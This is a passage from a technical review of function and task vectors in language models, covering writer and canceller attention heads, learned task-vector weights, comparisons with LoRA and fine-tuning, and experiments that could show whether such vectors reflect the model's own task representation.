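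Another reason to expect few learning heads in a mediation set for classification is that averaging a head's outputs can cancel the information that distinguishes the labels. Suppose a head writes $(1, -1, 4)$ for positive reviews and $(-1, 1, 4)$ for negative ones. Its mean output on a balanced set of prompts is $(0, 0, 4)$, which favours neither label. Replacing the head's output with this mean could not directly indicate which label to choose, however useful the head is in an ordinary run. Every method that stores mean outputs has this limitation. The argument is weaker for open-ended tasks such as antonyms, where the mean can represent an operation that later layers apply to the query.

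### Heads that oppose the correct answer

Some heads respond to the demonstrations but make the correct answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) calls these heads "cancellers" and the heads that support the correct answer "writers". The experiments used three Pythia models and two families of rules for labelling pairs of numbers A or B. One rule labels a pair A if its sum exceeds 7. The model had to infer the rule from four demonstrations in each prompt.

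Wang first shortlisted 20 to 30 heads for each model and rule family. The shortlist included heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended significantly on the demonstration labels, and heads whose direct contribution was largest in either direction. Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to measure how far each head's direct effect moved the answer towards the one the original rule required. Wang classed a head as a writer if it accounted for at least 5 per cent of the full change between the two prompts, and as a canceller if it moved the answer at least that far in the opposite direction. This gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six settings, counting a head twice if it had a role in both rule families.

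Wang then set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts per setting. In the table, the margin is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one.

| Rules and model | Writers, cancellers | Margin change without writers | Margin change without cancellers | Margin change without both | Accuracy before, and without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 8, 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6%, 61.4% |
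| Hierarchical, 1B | 9, 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6%, 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10, 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8%, 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | 8, 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6%, 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | 8, 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6%, 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11, 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2%, 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised the margin in every setting and raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. In the first row, the effects of the two groups almost exactly offset each other, so a researcher who removed both groups at once would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

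The accuracy gains call for some caution because the models did poorly on these tasks. If Wang drew rules and number pairs uniformly, always giving the more common label would score about 61 per cent on the hierarchical rules and 71 per cent on the modular ones. A model could therefore improve just by choosing that label more often. Replacing the cancellers with their mean outputs is a useful control because it preserves any constant preference for one label. This still raised the margin in all six settings, by 0.09 to 0.29, but accuracy changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points. Replacing the writers with their means even raised accuracy in all three modular settings, by 4.0 to 8.8 points. The evidence that cancellers oppose the correct answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing them improves performance.

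A head's role can also depend on the task. The groups kept their roles when Wang moved them between the two rule families. But in the smallest model, removing the cancellers found on the hierarchical rules lowered the correct antonym's score by 1.56, so these heads supported the answer on antonyms. Averaging the AIE over tasks would hide such a change, since effects of +0.05 on one task and −0.05 on another average to zero.

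Methods that rank heads by the size of an effect or a change, regardless of direction, may select either writers or cancellers. Wang took the 20 heads that had the largest effect, in either direction, when replaced by their means. These sets contained 1 of the 27 writers and 9 of the 14 cancellers across the hierarchical settings, but 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers across the modular settings. The deviation score and the sensitivity score of Ma and colleagues are also unsigned. The AIE keeps the sign, so a head that opposes the answer on most tasks should rank low. Wang did not test how far the writers and cancellers overlap with a mediation set chosen by AIE, so it is unclear whether a standard function vector contains any cancellers.

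Signed weights offer another way to deal with such heads. Let $t$ be a direction that supports the correct answer, and suppose that a writer's mean output is $2t$ and a canceller's is $-t$. Then

$$\text{both with equal weight:} \quad 2t + (-t) = t$$
$$\text{writer alone:} \quad 2t$$
$$\text{weights of } 1 \text{ and } -1\text{:} \quad 2t - (-t) = 3t$$

An equal sum can only include or omit the canceller. A mask that replaces outputs can set the canceller's output to $-t$ or leave it unchanged, and SITE's fractional weights can only blend those two outputs. LTV can reverse the head's stored output so that it supports the answer.

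A negative weight in LTV does not necessarily mean that a head is a canceller. About half the weights are negative before training starts, and a head that helps on its own can end up with a negative weight because subtracting its output cancels unwanted content from another head. Reversing a canceller may also interfere with a useful function. Wang cites earlier work on heads that improve the model's overall predictions by suppressing tokens that the rest of the model predicts too confidently.

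### Why different heads can work equally well

Low overlap would be a serious problem if only one set of heads could represent a task. But heads often write similar things. Take two heads in the same layer with mean outputs $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, where the first coordinate carries the task and the second has little effect. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Three different pairs of weights give

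$$(1, 0) \to (10, 1), \qquad (0, 1) \to (10, -1), \qquad (0.5, 0.5) \to (10, 0)$$

and all three vectors steer the model in nearly the same way. If one method selects only the first head and another selects only the second, they have no heads in common, yet both have found a good representation.

The same ambiguity affects learned weights. Suppose that the two heads have identical mean outputs and that the best vector is a single copy of that output, so the weights should add up to 1. Both weights then receive the same gradient at every step, so training changes them by the same amount. One run might start at $(0.8, -0.6)$ and end at $(1.2, -0.2)$, while another starts at $(-1.0, 0.4)$ and ends at $(-0.2, 1.2)$. The two runs produce the same vector, but they rank the heads in opposite orders, and each gives a negative weight to one of two equally useful heads. Such redundancy could leave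 a heatmap of the weights without any visible pattern even after successful training.

For methods that replace outputs, two heads must meet a stronger condition to be interchangeable, because replacement also removes a head's original output on the current prompt. Two heads in the same layer are interchangeable only if replacing either one's output produces the same change, $\bar a - a(p)$. Heads in different layers are even harder to interchange when each output stays at its own layer, because the layers between them would receive different inputs.

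Adler and colleagues' results on GPT-J fit this account. For past tenses, the deviation ranking and Todd and colleagues' set shared only four of their ten heads, but mean outputs from the two sets gave 97 and 100 per cent accuracy. For capitals they shared five, and both gave 76 per cent. Ten random heads gave between 0 and 1 per cent, so an arbitrary set is not enough. However, the shared heads may account for most of the accuracy. Injecting only the unshared heads' outputs would show whether those heads can substitute for each other.

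In Gemma, the sets share two or three heads on every task, but with deviations injected at each head's own layer, their accuracy differs by 7 points on antonyms and 76 on currencies. Overlap is a poor guide to accuracy, and low overlap alone does not show that either set is wrong. For LTV, comparing the layer vectors $v_\ell$ from several random seeds would be more informative than comparing the weights, because runs with quite different weights could still add nearly the same vectors to the model.

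## Whether a learned mixture shows how the model represents the task

Very different weights can produce nearly the same vectors. Saglam and colleagues nevertheless describe LTV as a way to approximate the "true" weights a model uses to represent a task, and they take its good results as support for this hypothesis.

On this reading, LTV uncovers something already in the model. It mixes only the outputs of the model's own heads, and it improves answers on prompts where ordinary in-context learning fails. In the regression experiments, weights fitted to one set of functions also worked on new functions of the same class.

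On the other reading, gradient descent trains a small adapter, an addition to a frozen model that improves its answers, and happens to build it from head outputs. Good accuracy then shows only that those outputs can be combined into a vector that steers the model, not that the model mixes them in the same proportions or forms such a vector at all.

### What the true weights would be

In an ordinary run, a layer adds all its heads' outputs to the residual stream at full strength. In a literal sense, then, the model gives every head a weight of one, and there are no weights to learn.

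LTV's weights also depend on what the prompt lacks. Suppose that a head writes $(3, 0)$ on a corrupted prompt and $(3, 1)$ on a proper one, where the second coordinate carries the task. To restore the proper output, LTV would have to add $(0, 1)$, but it can only add multiples of the mean output $(3, 1)$. The weight that comes closest is

$$w = \frac{(0,1) \cdot (3,1)}{(3,1) \cdot (3,1)} = \frac{1}{10}$$

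although the model uses this head at full strength. On a prompt with proper demonstrations, the best weight would be zero, because the task content is already there.

The hypothesis makes more sense if a head's true weight is defined more loosely, as how much the model's answer depends on the task information the head supplies. Researchers could check the learned weights against this dependence by removing heads during ordinary in-context learning, but accuracy with the learned vector does not measure it.

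### Whether LoRA's failure rules out adaptation

Saglam and colleagues argue against the adapter reading by comparing LTV with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large one. They applied it to four attention matrices in each of the 12 layers of their small GPT-2. At rank 8, each matrix of 256 by 256 numbers gets $2 \times 256 \times 8 = 4{,}096$ trainable parameters, so the total is

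$$4{,}096 \times 4 \times 12 = 196{,}608$$

or 2,048 times as many as LTV's 96. They trained LoRA for the same 2,000 steps on the same data, with prompts up to the maximum length. It brought no notable improvement on over-long prompts, and they conclude that LTV works by encoding the task and not by fine-tuning.

The result shows that extra trainable parameters are not enough by themselves. But the paper's explanation is that LoRA relies on the model's existing representations of position, so it cannot make up for position vectors that were never trained. That would be just as true if LTV were an adapter. LTV adds an offset directly to the residual stream at every layer, while LoRA changes how the attention heads process what is already there, so LoRA may have failed only because it could not make the kind of change that was needed.

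Training a small number of parameters can still adapt a model to a task. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* presents training a single vector as a form of fine-tuning. On film reviews, with Llama 3.1 8B, a vector of 4,096 numbers reached 92.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.6 per cent for a LoRA adapter with twice as many parameters. Prefix tuning, which trains additional keys and values for the attention heads to read, reached 85.7 per cent with as many parameters as the vector.

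A better control for regression would train one free offset per layer ($12 \times 256 = 3{,}072$ numbers) and use the same offsets for every function, so they could not encode which function a prompt uses. If they lowered the error on over-long prompts as much as LTV does, the improvement would not require supplying the function. Saglam and colleagues do not report such a test.

### What similar final states can show

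They also compare the model's last hidden states, the residual-stream vectors from which it makes its predictions. They measure how much the states at the maximum length differ from those of the unmodified model at the longest prompt length it was trained on. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Added to the model | Linear functions | Sparse linear functions | Neural networks |
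|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.098 | 1.110 | 0.103 |
| Function vector | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.223 |
| LTV trained on 56 demonstrations (126 for neural networks) | 0.532 | 0.260 | 0.016 |
| LTV trained on 101 demonstrations (201 for neural networks) | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.038 |

LTV brings the final hidden states closer to those of a model that does the task well, but some of this similarity necessarily follows from LTV's accuracy. The model's prediction is the dot product of the final hidden state with one learned vector, so any intervention that restores the right predictions must also restore the hidden state's component along that vector.

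The comparison also uses only one dimension of each set of states. Saglam and colleagues computed a singular value decomposition separately for each of the two sets of 25,600 states and kept the first component, which captures the most variation. They scaled this component to unit length and compared how the states were distributed along it. Suppose that the reference states are $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ and the modified ones are $(0, 30)$ and $(0, -30)$. Both sets give the scaled values 0.71 and −0.71, so the divergence is zero even though the two sets lie along perpendicular directions.

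Comparing distributions also ignores which state belongs to which prompt. If two prompts should lead to predictions of 3 and −3 and the model swaps them, both predictions are wrong but the distribution is unchanged.

In practice, the divergence does not closely track the error. Training LTV on 101 demonstrations instead of 56 lowered the divergence for linear functions from 0.532 to 0.300 but did not significantly reduce the error. For neural networks, the divergence rose from 0.016 to 0.038 between the two training lengths in the table.

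Even identical final states would not show that the model had reached them in the same way. Comparing states prompt by prompt at every layer would be more informative, but a match would still need careful interpretation, because vectors that are not mixtures of head outputs can have a similar effect. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, freely trained vectors also moved the hidden states of zero-shot prompts towards those of ordinary in-context learning, on three measures tracked across layers.

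Translating the intermediate states into words would not answer the question either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied 4,032 transfers of function vectors between prompt templates, across 12 tasks and six models. Nadaf expected steering to fail where the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into a prediction of the next word, could not decode the correct answer. Instead, the vectors often steered the model successfully even when the lens could not decode the answer at any intermediate layer. These vectors were differences between means, not sums over chosen heads, so the result may not apply exactly to LTV.

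### MTV against fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues compare MTV with fine-tuning on the same number of examples. A model fine-tuned on VizWiz scored 62.0 per cent on that dataset but only 25.1 per cent on OK-VQA. They conclude that fine-tuning gives an upper bound for performance on the dataset used for training but makes the model forget what it could do before, whereas MTV generalises to similar tasks.

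It is unclear which model they fine-tuned. The text names VILA, but the table lists the scores under Qwen-VL, and the difference matters.

| If the fine-tuned model was | OK-VQA before and after fine-tuning | Loss on OK-VQA | Lead over MTV on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 58.6%, 25.1% | 33.5 points | 16.4 points |
| VILA | 32.8%, 25.1% | 7.7 points | 6.8 points |

Fine-tuning did severe damage in the first case and modest damage in the second. Ma and colleagues later gave the same two scores for Qwen-VL, but they may have copied them from the table.

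The comparison also favours MTV on OK-VQA, because its score of 62.0 per cent comes from mean outputs and a mask both made for OK-VQA, while the fine-tuned model had trained only on VizWiz. When Huang and colleagues reused heads found on VizWiz, they still computed new means from OK-VQA demonstrations. A like-for-like test would inject the VizWiz means with the VizWiz mask while the model answers OK-VQA questions.

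Forgetting is weak evidence about how a model represents a task. MTV doesn't change the model's parameters, so a user can get the original model back by no longer injecting the vector. The same is true of a LoRA adapter that is stored separately, which the user can remove. Either addition can be removed whether or not it resembles something the model computes without it.

### A vector with no tie to the heads

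High accuracy does not seem to show that a vector is the model's own representation of the task, because a vector trained without any head outputs can steer the model better than one built from them. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, one freely trained vector at the last token of the middle layer gave an average zero-shot accuracy of 83.5 per cent over seven tasks. The function vector reached 37.3 per cent at the same place, and ordinary demonstrations slightly under 80 per cent.

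The trained vector did better than the function vector at every layer, not only the middle one, which may not be the best place for a function vector. When trained and injected at the fourth token of the prompt, it reached 78.4 per cent accuracy, against 2.7 per cent for the function vector. Gradient descent can evidently find a vector that works at a position where the model does not normally gather information about the task.

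Vectors that produce the right answer can also work in different ways. When the experimenters converted vectors trained for early layers directly into words, the words were unrelated. Later layers had to rotate these vectors towards the words for the task's labels. Vectors trained for late layers already pointed towards those words. An accuracy score would not show whether later layers must transform a vector or whether the vector already more or less supplies the possible answers.

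Training a vector on one task and using it on another gives further evidence of this. A vector trained on one test of whether a sentence follows from another scored 46.2 per cent on a second such test with the same labels, "true" and "false". Guessing between two labels would score about 50 per cent, so the vector had apparently taught the model which words to answer with, but not how to choose between them. On the other five tasks it scored between 0 and 1.3 per cent.

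*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a forum post, provides a more extreme case. Its vectors are all at right angles to one another, yet each makes a language model write code. Most produced Python, and the 893rd produced something like JavaScript. Suppose that the model had a single direction $d$ of its own for writing code. For 800 mutually orthogonal vectors $v_i$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{800} \cos^2(v_i, d) \le 1$$

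so the average squared cosine is at most $1/800$, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. Nearly all the vectors would then have to point almost at right angles to the model's own direction. They steer the model anyway.

The first reading could still be right. LTV's vectors can vary in far fewer directions than a free vector, so LTV is less likely to find a solution unrelated to the model's own. Free training may also sometimes arrive at the model's own representation. But when a vector with no tie to the heads steers at least as well, steering accuracy can't identify that representation.

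### Vectors that pass the checks with the wrong task

A vector may score well on a task without representing it. In an informal experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, described in a 2026 forum post, the experimenters extracted function vectors for moving a month forward by $k$ places, so that "March" becomes "June" when $k = 3$. They varied how many different months appeared in the demonstrations, from all twelve down to four, and kept the number of demonstrations per prompt the same.

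The vectors passed three common checks. The model could do the task from the demonstrations, vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and injecting the vectors raised zero-shot accuracy. Even the worst vectors, which came from demonstrations with only September to December, raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26. But they made the model name the month just before or after the one in the query 95 per cent of the time, more or less regardless of $k$.

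The average hid this because a neighbouring month is sometimes right or nearly right. A model that got shifts of 0, 1 and 11 right and failed on all the others would score

$$\frac{3}{12} = 0.25$$

which is close to the measured accuracy. The experimenters therefore left out those three shifts and subtracted the share of neighbouring months from the share of correct answers. The result was +0.35 with demonstrations from all twelve months and −0.94 with September to December. Fewer months also made the task easier for the model to do from demonstrations, so that check looked better as the vectors got worse. None of 672 combinations of layer and strength repaired the faulty vectors.

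This evidence comes from one model and one family of tasks. LTV trains against correct answers, so a vector that ignored $k$ would have a high loss if training covered the shifts evenly. Even so, it would help to name the most likely substitute for a task and count how often the model produces it. For sentiment, the substitute would be answering "positive" or "negative" regardless of the review. For regression, it would be correcting the effect of an untrained position without supplying the function.

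### Tests that would separate the readings

Four further experiments could help to show whether LTV's weights reflect the model's own use of its heads.

| Test | If they do | If they form an adapter | Run for LTV? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn weights for random vectors, or for mean outputs from another task | Accuracy should fall sharply | Much of the gain may remain | No |
| Train from several random starts | The layer vectors should agree | They may also agree | No |
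| Remove highly weighted heads during ordinary in-context learning | Accuracy should fall more than with random heads | The loss need not be larger | No |
| Apply one task's weights to another task's mean outputs | The weights should keep some of their value | They may be of little use | Only on new functions of the same class |

The first test matters most, because learned weights can make a useful vector from unsuitable parts. Suppose that two heads have the mean outputs $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ on translation prompts, and that the model needs the vector $(1, -1)$ to produce antonyms. Weights of 2 and −3 give

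$$2 \times (2, 1) - 3 \times (1, 1) = (1, -1)$$

although neither output has anything to do with antonyms. This is easy in two dimensions. In GPT-J, 16 random vectors per layer could match a given direction among 4,096 only with a cosine of about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$. In the small GPT-2, eight vectors in 256 dimensions could reach about 0.18. Mean outputs from another task would be a harder control to beat than random vectors, because they come from the same heads and may share a lot of their content with the right ones. Adler and colleagues tried random heads and Park and colleagues tried the heads that SITE had left out, but neither group learned new weights for them.

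Agreement between training runs is less decisive. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* trained each task's vector five times and found that the five pointed in similar directions, though less so in the Llama 3 models than in Llama 2. These vectors aren't derived from the attention heads, so their agreement shows that training has a stable solution, but not that the model uses it. Disagreement between LTV's layer vectors, however, would be evidence against the method recovering a single set of true values.

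Removing heads would directly test the looser definition of a true weight. Yin and Steinhardt did this for heads with a high average indirect effect, but no one seems to have done it for LTV. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, removing the 10 per cent of later heads that respond most strongly to an injected vector reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads. But those heads use the vector, whereas LTV's weights are supposed to identify the heads that supply it.

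LTV's regression weights work on new functions, but this is a limited kind of transfer, and a general correction for over-long prompts would transfer in the same way. No one has reported testing whether the weights transfer from one word task to another. The closest results are for MTV's masks. Huang and colleagues found heads for VILA on flowers and used them with mean outputs from birds, which gave 89.9 per cent accuracy. Heads found on birds gave 89.7 per cent, but VILA already scored 88.4 per cent without MTV, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

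For LTV, one could learn weights on antonyms and combine them with mean outputs from translation prompts. The test queries should have no demonstrations, because weights trained on shuffled labels might otherwise transfer just by counteracting the shuffled labels.
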